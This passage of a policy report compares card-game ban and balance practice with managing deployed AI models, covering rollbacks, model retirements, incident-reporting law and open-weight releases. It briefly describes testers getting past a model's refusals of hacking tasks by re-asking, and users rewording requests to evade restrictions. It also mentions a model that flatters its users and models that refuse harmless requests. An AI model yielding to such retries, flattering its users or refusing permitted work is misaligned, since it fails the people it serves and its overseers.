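Klomparens and colleagues based this ban partly on Mono-Red's play rate at competitive events and its win rate in Wizards' own data. Those figures may not show how well the deck would do after Vivi left. Suppose half the field plays the leading deck. A rival that beats the leader 60 percent of the time and everything else 50 percent of the time wins 55 percent of its matches, but will win only 50 percent once the leader is gone. Another rival that beats the leader 45 percent of the time and everything else 57 percent of the time wins 51 percent now, but will win 57 percent after the leader is gone. The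 steward therefore needs win rates that exclude matches against the leading deck, and Wizards did not publish those.

Wizards' other argument, that Screaming Nemesis limited counterplay, was better. Players usually beat fast red decks by gaining life or by blocking with large creatures, and Nemesis was good against both. Removing it would restore counterplay whether or not Mono-Red was about to take over. Wizards accepted that some versions of the deck did not use Nemesis, including one that had just won a large tournament, but thought opponents had better ways to attack those versions.

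Nobody can say whether the ban was necessary, because a new set that included Badgermole Cub went on sale later in November and changed Standard within two weeks of the ban.

A year later, Wizards took a more cautious approach to the Eldrazi decks in Modern. It banned two of their cards and said it would keep watching two others, Kozilek's Command and Emrakul, the Promised End. Hall reports that Wizards hoped the bans would make the cards it was watching less powerful too. The ban on Malevolent Rumble also hurt weaker decks that had relied on the card, but Wizards thought it was too strong for Modern and would lead to more bans if it stayed.

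Before restricting a model, an AI developer can ask what users will do instead. If the developer stops a chatbot from editing photos of real people, some users will upload a photo and ask for a "new" picture of someone who looks identical. The developer can test this workaround before announcing the restriction, and block both kinds of request at the same time.

### Nadu and the danger of a late repair

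Nadu became a problem because of a change Wizards made to avoid a different problem. For most of its development, the card rewarded its owner only when an opponent targeted something. It also let its owner play creatures and other lasting cards during an opponent's turn. Late in development, other staff worried that this second ability would cause trouble in Commander, a popular casual format. The lead designer removed it and, to give the card a new purpose, rewrote the reward so that players could trigger it themselves.

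He missed how the card would interact with zero-mana abilities, and so did the last colleagues to see it. There was no time left to playtest it. At the Pro Tour that summer, Nadu decks won 59 percent of their matches, and one won the tournament. Their turns were also extremely long because players had to work through a complicated loop by hand.

Making changes earlier helps only up to a point because, as Magic's head designer wrote in *The Nadu Situation*, there is always a last day for changes, wherever a company puts it. The lead designer drew a more useful lesson. He had known at the time that he didn't fully understand the new text, and he thought he should have asked more people or fallen back on something he understood better.

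For an AI developer in a hurry, this favours a rollback over new training. Millions of people have already used the earlier version, so the developer knows most of its faults. A version retrained over a weekend may fix the visible fault but introduce several that nobody has looked for. Changed instructions are safer because the developer can withdraw them within hours, but they need testing too. In April 2026, Anthropic reversed an instruction to keep Claude's messages short after only four days.

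A careful repair can also fix one problem and leave another. An early version of Amped Raptor, from the same set as Nadu, enabled a deck that led to dull games with very long turns. After several unsuccessful changes, Wizards redesigned the card. The redesign dealt with that deck, but Wizards banned the card from Modern six months after its release.

### Testing a change before and after release

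Game designers can test some changes without human players. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* did this for the digital card game Hearthstone. AI players competed with a fixed set of decks before and after changes to the cards. An algorithm then searched for combinations of changes that brought the decks' win rates close to 50 percent while altering the cards as little as possible.

Such a test can rule out a change that is clearly too strong in far less time than human play would take. But it covers only the decks and styles of play that the researchers supply. Nadu was strong but not obviously worth banning until top players spent weeks refining the deck for the Pro Tour. A test using AI players with an early version of the deck would have underestimated the card's strength.

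Even real matches can mislead if they are played under the wrong conditions. The Nadu deck was weaker online, where each player has limited time and the full loop was impractical. Klomparens and colleagues wrote that few Legacy players used Nadu decks online despite their good results, partly because the decks were so awkward to operate. Wizards banned Nadu in Legacy in November 2025, more than a year after banning it in Modern.

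An AI developer can use a second model to simulate users in thousands of conversations with the changed system. This has the same weakness, since the simulated users may never try what real people try. A better way to test a new filter is to run it on live traffic for a day without letting it block anything, and count what it would have blocked. In the earlier example, the developer would discover the 9,990 harmless requests before annoying anybody. This is a poor idea in an emergency, because the harm continues during the test.

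After a change, the developer can compare the result with its own forecast, as Riot Games began doing for *League of Legends* in 2020. Suppose Riot's designers expect a buff to raise a champion's win rate from 48 to 50 percent, and the rate rises to 53. The buff did two and a half times as much as intended, but without a written forecast the designers might miss this, because the champion may still be within Riot's limits. Riot looks for such cases and corrects them.

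The forecast should include side effects. A developer might predict that a new instruction will halve the rate of flattery and leave programming ability unchanged. If flattery halves but programming scores drop by 3 percent, the change has not worked as intended.

Small changes can also add up, so Riot considers extra nerfs whenever more than half of its champion changes are buffs. AI developers are more likely to drift towards caution, since each embarrassing answer creates pressure for another safeguard, while refusals of harmless requests rarely make the news. A developer could copy Riot's rule by reviewing its last twenty safety changes. If more than half made the model refuse more, the developer would look for the filter that most often blocks harmless requests and consider loosening it.

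Some of these problems are easier to correct with a patch than with a ban. Wizards banned Vivi Ornitier in Standard but only weakened it in Alchemy, where the company can rewrite cards. Klomparens and colleagues reported that this and other Alchemy edits had made the leading decks weaker but kept them playable. But edits can go wrong. In March 2025, Wizards was watching another Alchemy deck whose win rate had become impressive since the company rewrote two of its cards.

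### High Tide: a trial that ended in a second ban

A steward can present the reversal of an old ban as a trial. On March 31, 2025, Wizards did this for two cards in Pauper, the format for common cards, at the suggestion of the panel that oversees the format. One of them, Prophetic Prism, returned with hardly any discussion and stayed legal.

High Tide, which lets a player produce a lot of mana in one turn, caused more trouble. Players soon built a deck with it that won by casting a long chain of spells. On November 10, after 32 weeks, Wizards banned the card again, citing the deck's strong results, how long the chain took to complete, how little fun the deck was to play against, and how sharply it divided the format into good and bad match-ups.

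The second ban doesn't mean the trial was a mistake. Wizards had no other way to learn how a modern High Tide deck would perform, and players knew from the start that the card might not stay. Because the two cards on trial had separate effects, Wizards could keep one and reject the other. But the trial was slow. A scheduled review in June passed without a change to Pauper, and opponents had to put up with the deck until November.

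Other trials have no end date. In 2021 Wizards unbanned the creature Lurrus in Vintage after changing a rule that had made it too strong, and called this an experiment that it was willing to reverse. In the company's March 2025 announcement, Eric Engelhard wrote that Wizards was still willing to ban the card again, but described the threshold for doing so as "fuzzy". This leaves Wizards free to decide later, but a player who buys the card has little idea whether it will stay legal. An AI developer that restores a feature on trial should therefore say when the trial ends and what result would make the feature permanent.

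### Google's pause on images of people

In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini chatbot became able to make pictures of people, users discovered that it was producing absurd historical scenes, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. On February 22, Google stopped it from making any images of people but still let it make other kinds of image.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained on the company's blog the next day that the feature had two faults. Google had adjusted it to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some harmless requests. At least the first fault was a side effect of trying to avoid a known problem with earlier image generators, which had often shown only one type of person.

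The pause blocked many requests unrelated to the historical errors, such as a picture of a woman walking a dog. Refusing only historical scenes would have kept most uses available, but it would not have fixed the excessive caution and might have missed other requests that went wrong. The feature was also only three weeks old, so few people had come to depend on it.

The length of the pause is harder to defend. A few days after it began, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within weeks. Google announced its return on August 28, 188 days after the pause began, with a new image model, Imagen 3, and at first only for paying users writing in English. Google also excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of children, and very violent or sexual scenes. In effect, it replaced a total restriction with a staged release and narrower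 limits. It could have tested a similar approach with a small group much sooner, using the old model and a filter, to learn whether the narrower limits were enough.

Google had used a broader measure with Gemini, but in January 2026 X began with a narrow restriction on Grok that left the abuse possible. X had a much stronger case than Google for switching off the whole feature on the first day and working out the exceptions afterwards, because Grok's images hurt identifiable people, whereas Gemini's errors mostly embarrassed Google.

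## Who decides, and what affected users are owed

Google and X each judged a product they also hoped to profit from, and most people who run games and AI models do the same. A publisher may leave a strong card alone because it is still selling packs that contain it. An AI developer may keep a flattering model because people return to it every day, or retire an old one because it is expensive to run. Outsiders can rarely tell the motive from the decision. Game communities have tried two other ways to decide, a vote among the players and a committee of volunteers.

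### How Pokémon players vote on a ban

Smogon, the community that writes its own rules for Pokémon battles, divides Pokémon into tiers by strength. People play on a free online simulator, where they can use any Pokémon their tier allows. Each tier has a council of experienced players, which can call a *suspect test* when it thinks a Pokémon may be too strong. Players who reach a certain rating then vote on whether to ban it.

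Players usually start the test with a new account and play ranked matches until a deadline. Their rating, GXE, estimates the percentage of matches they would win against a random opponent. In a 2024 discussion of the main tier, the required GXE ranged from about 80 to 84, depending on how many games a player had played. In *SV OU Suspect Reform*, the player 3d calculated that the 500 highest-ranked players had an average GXE of about 78.3 and proposed raising the requirement by two points.

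Some tests combine rating and experience in one score:

score = 40 × GXE × 2^(−*B* ÷ games played)

The last part of the formula lowers the score of anyone who has played few games, because their rating may be largely due to luck. The organisers choose *B*, and a higher value requires more games. Smogon (2025), the rules for a test of Alolan Ninetales in a lower tier, set *B* at 7 and required voters to have a score of 2,800. A player rated 85 could qualify after 25 games, one rated 80 after 37, and one rated 71 only after 343. A player rated 70 could never qualify, because 40 × 70 is 2,800 and the last part of the formula is always below 1.

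The majority needed also varies. Ninetales needed more than half of the votes for a ban, while an October 2025 test described by Smogon (2025) required 60 percent. A 55 percent vote for a ban would pass under the first rule but not the second. A participant in the 2024 discussion explained that the higher figure ensures a clear majority for changing the status quo, and isn't meant to guard against bad voters. This fits Smogon's general policy, as set out by shiloh, that anyone who proposes a ban or an unban must show why it is necessary, and not just argue that a ban would do no harm.

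A council can sometimes skip the vote with a *quick ban*. In Monotype, where all the Pokémon on a team share a type, four of the seven council members can call a suspect test, but all seven must agree to a quick ban of something new, according to Smogon. Corporal Levi describes stricter rules for another tier. Its council considers quick bans only right after a major change outside its control, such as a new generation of games, and warns players at least a week before a possible ban. After a vote changes the tier's rules, the council waits at least two weeks before another test to let the metagame settle.

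Players complain that the rating requirement selects the wrong voters. One participant in the 2024 discussion admitted to building weak teams designed mainly to beat inexperienced opponents quickly. Someone who qualifies this way may have rarely faced the suspect Pokémon in a serious match. Another participant recalled that people had "cheated in droves" to qualify for a vote on an older generation of games. The council also keeps some decisions for itself. Voters decide whether a Pokémon is broken, but shiloh considers complicated policy questions unsuitable for a public test.

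Smogon's voters have an advantage that would be hard to reproduce for AI. They can all use the suspect and all have to face it, so each voter experiences both the benefit and the harm. The simulator is also free, so nobody loses money. If ChatGPT's users voted on a feature that helps students write essays, most of the students' teachers would have no vote. A fair vote on Grok's image editing would have had to include the people in the photos, many of whom had never used Grok.

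### The Commander bans of September 2024

Commander is Magic's most popular format. It is usually a social game for four people, each with a 100-card deck led by a chosen creature, the commander. Players created the format, and for nearly 20 years a small volunteer group, the Commander Rules Committee, decided which cards to ban.

On September 23, 2024, the Commander Rules Committee banned Mana Crypt, Jeweled Lotus, Dockside Extortionist and Nadu, Winged Wisdom, its first bans since 2021. Few people objected to losing Nadu, which had already caused trouble elsewhere. The other three cards produced a lot of mana early in the game. The committee's *September 2024 Quarterly Update* (2024) explained that Mana Crypt or Jeweled Lotus could give a player five mana on the second turn, compared with two from lands alone. A fast start had once been risky because three opponents would attack the leader.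 But Wizards of the Coast had since printed stronger cards for the middle of the game, which the leader could use to stay ahead until the end.

By the same criteria, the committee should have banned Sol Ring, another early source of mana. The members admitted this but left the card legal because they thought Commander would not be the same format without it. They were candid about the exception, but players could not have predicted the bans from the committee's criteria alone.

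The bans took effect the same day, according to Wizards of the Coast's *Commander Banned and Restricted Announcement September 23 2024* (2024). Zupke (2024), in *Huge Announcement from Commander Rules Committee*, counted 503,251 listed decks with Mana Crypt, 347,983 with Dockside Extortionist and 338,331 with Jeweled Lotus. Before the bans, Mana Crypt sold for $160 to $180 on eBay, Jeweled Lotus for about $100 and Dockside Extortionist for about $70. After the bans, the trade news site ICv2 reported that all three sold for less than half as much and that some shops held copies worth less than they had paid for them.

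Nobody has published a reliable total for these losses. Many listed decks exist only online, and some players use one copy in several decks. If one listed deck in ten represented a real Mana Crypt that lost $80, their owners would have lost about $4 million on that card alone.

The committee had once kept a public list of cards it was watching. In answers to players' questions, quoted in PC Gamer's *WoTC forced to take over popular Magic*, it said it had stopped because the list upset people when no ban followed, slowed the committee's response to problems, and moved losses to players who paid less attention to the news.

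Warning players that a card may be banned can spread the loss among them without reducing it. Suppose a card costs $100 and will be worth $40 after a ban. Without a warning, its owner loses $60. With one, the price might fall to $70 while people wait for the decision. An owner who reads the warning can then sell and lose only $30, but the buyer, who probably missed the news, loses another $30 when the ban comes.

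Advance notice is much more useful to people who rely on an AI model, because they have nothing to resell. A company with two months' warning can test a replacement and rewrite the instructions it gives the model, which reduces its loss without passing it to anyone else.

The committee also faced suspicion about its interests. Star City Games' *Commander RC Has No Desire To Roll Back Latest Bans* reports that members denied selling their copies of the cards before the bans. The committee had voted four to one without telling its advisory group about the decision, although some advisers had joined earlier discussions of the cards. It accepted that it could have handled the announcement better but refused to reverse the bans because prices would have swung again.

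Many players welcomed the bans, according to Rascal's *Finance bros and harassment force MTG’s biggest player-owned format into corporate hands*. Others started a petition to remove the committee, and a prominent adviser resigned (ICv2, 2024). Some people published members' personal information and made threats of violence that a moderator of the format's online community described as credible. Committee member Jim Lapage asked Wizards of the Coast for help, and on September 30, a week after the bans, the committee handed the format to the company. Wizards concluded in *On the Future of Commander* that the task had outgrown "the scope and safety of being attached to any five people".

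The volunteers had less reason than Wizards to protect sales, but they lacked the security staff, lawyers and paid time that a company has. Stewards who make unpopular decisions under their own names need protection as well as independence.

### The publisher takes over

Wizards had a clear financial interest in the cards it now controlled. It had recently reprinted Jeweled Lotus and Mana Crypt as prizes in packs of two new sets, and some players suspected that the bans had been delayed until the packs were sold. The committee had discussed early mana with Wizards for some time, but it is unclear how much the company knew about the date of the bans.

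When the moderator of a company broadcast asked whether profit would influence future bans, Aaron Forsythe, by then Wizards' vice president of game design, replied that his team cared about the game. Wolf (2024), in *Gavin Verhey and Aaron Forsythe on Commander's Future*, also records his more practical argument that Wizards makes money by keeping Magic fun for as many people as possible, so driving players away is bad business. This is a good reason to expect Wizards to remove a card that ruins the game for most players, but a weaker reason to expect it to remove one that annoys a minority and sells a lot of packs.

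Wizards kept some outside influence through a panel of 17 players, including former committee members, from several countries. Wizards pays the panellists, which may make them less independent, but also encourages them to criticise its decisions in public. Verhey writes in *Introducing the Commander Format Panel* that majority opinion should usually prevail, but he and other Wizards designers make the final decisions and want any anger directed at the company.

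Buyers seem to have expected Wizards to be more lenient than the committee. Within days of the transfer, Mana Crypt rose from $113 to $134 on one American site, according to Wargamer's *Banned MTG cards that tanked in value are actually now rising*. So far, those buyers have been wrong. In April 2025, Wizards unbanned five cards but kept all three expensive ones banned, which the overwhelming majority of the panel supported (Verhey, 2025). Ten months later, it unbanned the spell Biorhythm and, with one limit on its use, the creature Lutri, but again kept Jeweled Lotus banned (Verhey, 2026).

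A company that cared only about selling reprints would probably have brought the expensive cards back. But neither review banned anything, which fits both a publisher protecting its products and one that had promised players a period of stability.

Even announcing a review can move prices. Wizards plans a Commander update on December 14, 2026, and buyers began betting that Jeweled Lotus would be unbanned. *Market For High Power Commander Staples Heats Up Following Ban Announcement* (Guest, 2026) reports that 152 near-mint copies sold on one site from November 27 to 30, or 38 a day, compared with three a day over the previous six months. The price rose nearly 31 percent in a month, to $49.53.

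### Refunds in digital games

Wizards cannot easily refund a printed card, because it does not know who owns the card or what they paid. A digital publisher knows who owns each card. In Hearthstone, Blizzard Entertainment's digital card game, players make cards from a currency called dust and can destroy cards to recover some of it. A card of the highest rarity costs 1,600 dust to make and normally returns 400. After Blizzard weakens a card, it usually gives players about two weeks to destroy the card for a full refund.

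Hearthstone's *24.2.2 Patch Notes* list a change to Wildheart Guff, a card that had given its owner extra mana to spend immediately. After the change, the owner had to wait a turn to spend that mana. Players could then keep the card or exchange it for something else.

The refund covers only the weakened card. If ten other cards in a deck are useless without that card, the player still loses what they spent on those ten. But refunds reduce the harm of weakening a card that didn't need it, so by the earlier rule Blizzard can act on weaker evidence than Wizards can with printed cards.

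An AI developer could refund the unused part of a subscription when it removes a major feature, or give business customers credit towards the cost of moving, but customers who broke the rules should get nothing. Fully compensating customers for every lost hour would be a mistake, because a developer that expected a huge bill might leave a harmful model running.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o, twice

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers kept their access.

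Users protested at once. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its personality. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying users, and he soon acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. By August 12, all paying users could choose GPT-4o again. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

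OpenAI could reverse this decision more easily than the Commander committee could reverse its bans. It had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, so restoring the model did not mean abandoning a fix, and there was no resale market to disturb.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users only fifteen days' notice. Developers who used the ChatGPT version of the model in their own software had received about three months' notice of its removal.

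OpenAI justified the retirement by reporting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates demand, because people on the free service could not choose the model. If 5 percent of users pay, for example, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who had the choice. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent is also several hundred thousand people.

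OpenAI was facing lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. Families who blamed the model for a death had a stake in its future, as did users who found it comforting, but the usage figures included only the users.

### Notice before a model disappears

Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of such models for as long as the company exists. This lets Anthropic restore a model if retiring it turns out to be a mistake, though preservation alone does not give users access.

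These promises suit planned retirements, but a developer can't sensibly give 60 days' notice before stopping a chatbot from editing photos of strangers to undress them. After an emergency intervention, the developer owes users a prompt explanation, a date for reviewing the measure, and a way to retrieve their work. Users who depend on the model for something important also need a fallback, which the developer should have agreed with them beforehand.

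Notice of a planned change should match the time people need to adapt. Sixty days may be enough to replace the model behind a shopping assistant, but a hospital may need longer to test a new one. People who use a chatbot for companionship need notice too, even though they have no software to rewrite. OpenAI's record suggests that consumers get less notice than businesses, perhaps because consumers have no contract to negotiate.

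### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, these developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply, turns this into deadlines:

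| Incident involving the model | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time starts when the developer learns that the model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

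A reporting deadline does not require anyone to repair the model. If a developer had learned on December 31 of a surge like the one on Grok, and the 15-day limit applied, its report would have been due on January 15, one day after X imposed its second restriction.

The Commission can also intervene directly by requesting, under Article 93, that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

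The act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on "society as a whole", which could in principle cover distortion. But the Commission would have to connect a harm such as overwhelmed conferences to a particular model's capabilities, and there is little evidence of such a link.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law does not give the state the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn.

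New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments dropped that ban.

Three major proposals in the US Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law as of December 4, 2026.

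### Who should be able to order a rollback

Legal powers are too slow for most emergencies, so someone inside the company has to be able to act. The product team knows the model best and can roll it back fastest, but it is also the team most likely to suffer if usage falls.

In the earlier example of a seven-day wait, a needless rollback did 400 units of harm, a week's delay did 700, and the threshold for acting at once was 36 percent. If the product team counts only a tenth of the harm to outsiders, its threshold rises to 400 / (400 + 70), or 85 percent. A safety officer whom the company blames for every miss may have the opposite bias. If that officer counts only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, the threshold falls to 40 / (40 + 700), or about 5 percent.

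Moving the whole decision to the safety officer would therefore replace one bias with another. It would be better to let the officer order a reversible measure, such as a rollback or switching off a feature, for a week without the product team's consent. Extending the measure would require approval from a group that includes the officer, the product team and someone who represents people outside the company. The product team could present evidence of any harm the measure was causing, but could not end it early on its own.

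Monotype's council must be unanimous to impose a quick ban because these bans do not expire. One person can safely have more power when the measure ends automatically. The officer would still need access to the product team's data, engineers who will carry out the order, and a salary that does not depend on how much the model is used. The company should announce the decision in its own name so that angry users do not target one person.

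A government or an independent auditor could hold the same power and would be less influenced by the company's incentives. But outsiders would usually learn of a problem later and know less about what a rollback might break. They are better suited to reviewing whether the officer used the power properly, and to stepping in when a company has seen the evidence and done nothing.

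## Where the comparison between games and AI holds and fails

Researchers have used AI to balance games, but nobody appears to have published a comparison between balancing a game and managing a deployed AI model. The lessons here are therefore this report's own inferences, and whether each one holds depends on how similar the two situations are.

### Lessons that carry over

Early data mislead in both fields because people change what they do. In Magic, early results often exaggerate a deck's strength, since opponents haven't prepared for it yet. With AI, early results may understate a harm, because some users are still learning how to get the harmful behaviour. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but testers got round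 this by asking again a few times. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer. An AI developer therefore can't assume that time will make the problem smaller.

Different groups also experience the same AI model differently, as League players of different ranks do with a champion. But the groups affected by an AI model are harder to identify. Riot can sort players by rank from its own account records, while a chatbot's developer has no records of the teachers who mark essays written with it, so it has to find them and ask.

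People build on AI models much as Magic players build decks around cards, but they usually have more to lose. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while a company that buys software may not know which model it uses and may discover that it depends on that model only when the model is withdrawn.

The steward's own measures of success can hide harm in both fields, but this problem is more serious for AI because game publishers get clearer warnings from the market. Attendance at Standard events dipped while Vivi Ornitier was legal, which gave Wizards a commercial reason to act. A chatbot, however, can gain users because of its fault. The flattering version of GPT-4o did best in OpenAI's A/B test, and X announced record engagement during the surge of Grok images.

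### Harms without a scoreboard

The average win rate in a two-player game is always 50 percent, because each win is somebody else's loss, so a deck that wins 55 percent of its matches is above average. A chatbot has no such midpoint. If teachers spend four hours a week checking for machine-written work, the developer can't tell how much of that the chatbot caused unless someone measured their workload before launch. Harms also come in different units, such as hours of checking and humiliating pictures, and people won't agree on how many hours equal one picture. Riot's method can still work if the developer sets a separate limit and baseline for each harm, but it can't produce one number that shows whether the model is "balanced".

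Waiting for players to find a counter is a poor model for AI developers when the harm reaches people who never chose to take part. A League player who hates a champion can ban it for a match or play something else, but a woman can't opt out of someone else editing her photo with Grok. The developer also has less information about this kind of harm. Wizards can count the players who stop coming to tournaments, but harm to people who never used Grok doesn't show up as cancelled subscriptions.

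The game record is least useful for rare, severe harms. Riot changes dozens of champions a year and soon sees the results, so its designers can make many mistakes and still improve. A developer can't learn about catastrophes this way. Suppose it wants to know whether each new model has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Fifty releases would pass without a catastrophe 61 percent of the time at the higher risk and 95 percent of the time at the lower, so a clean record would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the risk were low. To reach the score of 19 used earlier in Wald's test, the developer would need about 325 safe releases in a row, which would take more than a century at one release every four months. It has to rely instead on tests before release, near misses, and an understanding of how the catastrophe could happen.

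Some AI users also want the harmful behaviour. In a Magic match, one player may love a strong card, but the opponent has good reason to complain about it. By contrast, someone who enjoys flattery, or who asks for a picture of a stranger undressed, is satisfied with the result, and a thumbs-up from that person records the harm as a success. Such users also look for ways round a restriction. MTG Arena rejects any deck with a banned card, whereas an AI developer has to keep checking whether people have found new wording that works. The lesson from games about choosing a precise remedy still applies, but the developer should expect to revise the remedy repeatedly.

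### When restricted users go elsewhere

Wizards can keep a card out of all official Standard tournaments by banning it, but when an AI developer restricts its model, users may be able to get the same behaviour from a rival's model.

Suppose a restriction completely stops a harm on one model. Let *s* be the share of the harmful use that moves to a rival, and let *r* be how harmful that use is there, relative to the original model. The remaining harm is *s* × *r* of the original amount, so the restriction reduces total harm only if *s* × *r* is less than 1. If 60 percent of the use moves to a rival where it is equally harmful, total harm falls by 40 percent. If it is twice as harmful there, total harm rises by 20 percent.

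An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks warns that every compliance requirement risks pushing software developers towards less regulated alternatives, possibly including Chinese-hosted ones with no screening. If that happened, *r* would be high, but the article doesn't establish how many people would move. An AI developer could estimate *s* by restricting a feature in one region first, then asking users there what they did instead.

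In some cases *r* is well below 1. Grok did much of its harm by posting the images in public, in replies to the women's own photos. Someone who moved to an obscure app could still make such an image, but would have to find another way to show it to the victim and her followers. Even if all of these users had moved, restricting Grok could have reduced the harm.

A developer might keep a harmful feature on the grounds that users would only go elsewhere. Anthropic used a related argument when it replaced its commitment to pause. A company that wants to keep a profitable feature has a motive to overestimate both *s* and *r*, so a developer that relies on this argument should publish its estimates so that outsiders can challenge them.

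A regulator could impose the same restriction on every hosted model, but people could still run models whose weights are public.

### Models that nobody can recall

As AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its control over the model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people download that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release.

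*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the usual safety procedures to open-weight models. It comes from Concordia AI, a nonprofit-style enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself. Many standard procedures don't work for public weights because they assume that the developer can restrict access or roll back a release. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it on ordinary data. Tse and colleagues conclude that the test thresholds that trigger precautions before release should be more conservative than for a hosted model.

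The rule from the earlier example shows roughly how much more cautious developers should be with open models. With a seven-day wait, the threshold for acting at once was 36 percent. If people could keep using the harmful model for 500 days, at the same 100 units of harm a day, the harm would be 50,000 units and the threshold would fall below 1 percent. Withholding a useful open model might do more harm than a needless rollback, since researchers and small companies would lose it too. But even if that harm were 4,000 units, ten times the figure for the rollback, the threshold would be only about 7 percent. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because the developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out.

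The best argument for a higher threshold is that somebody else may soon publish an equally capable model. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a rival would publish an equivalent model in 100 days, this release adds only 100 days of harm, or 10,000 units. With a loss of 4,000 units from withholding it, the threshold rises to 29 percent. But every developer can make this argument, as with Anthropic's argument about its rivals, and each release then helps to justify the next.

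Public weights do protect users from one kind of false alarm. AISI notes that they give people a dependable base that the provider can't change or retire. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the users who protested at losing it could have found another company to run it. But publishing the weights would also have kept the flattering version available to anyone who wanted it.

Tse and colleagues leave out systemic risks, which would include much of what this report calls distortion, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes these risks worse than hosting the model does. That seems reasonable for how a distortion begins, since a flood of conference papers is just as large if they were written with a hosted chatbot. But the developer of a hosted chatbot could still change it after the conference complained.

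### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took a precaution of this kind in October 2026. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Before publishing the weights, it tried to make the model worse at hacking.

Moonshot noticed that its Kimi model became better at exploiting security flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

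Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. For each task, both models had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, using the program's source code, a short hint and the finished program. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent.

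In game terms, Moonshot applied a small nerf to a very large buff. The cuts doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but its score of 81 percent was still far above the 33.3 percent scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

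Moonshot argued that attackers could already get something better. It said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and by its own count DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent. It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own old software. The comparison with DeepSeek is more relevant to misuse, because a closed model's developer can watch for attackers and close their accounts. But DeepSeek's lead was under five points, and without the cuts Moonshot's model would have been slightly ahead.

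Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers some hope that this would be difficult. In that study, models trained from the start without material on biological threats resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training. Kimi is a harder case because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot also made its cuts late, since K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and inherits whatever K3 had already learned. The 9.5-point reduction may therefore shrink once determined people start retraining the model.

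TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that the weights were out, so people had used the hosted version for less than two weeks. Such a period could serve as a trial before the weights are released, which can't be undone, particularly if the developer says beforehand what findings would make it postpone the release. A fixed date makes postponing harder because customers plan around it. Even so, Moonshot's published comparison of the model with and without the cuts is useful, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same.

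### Removing open models already in use

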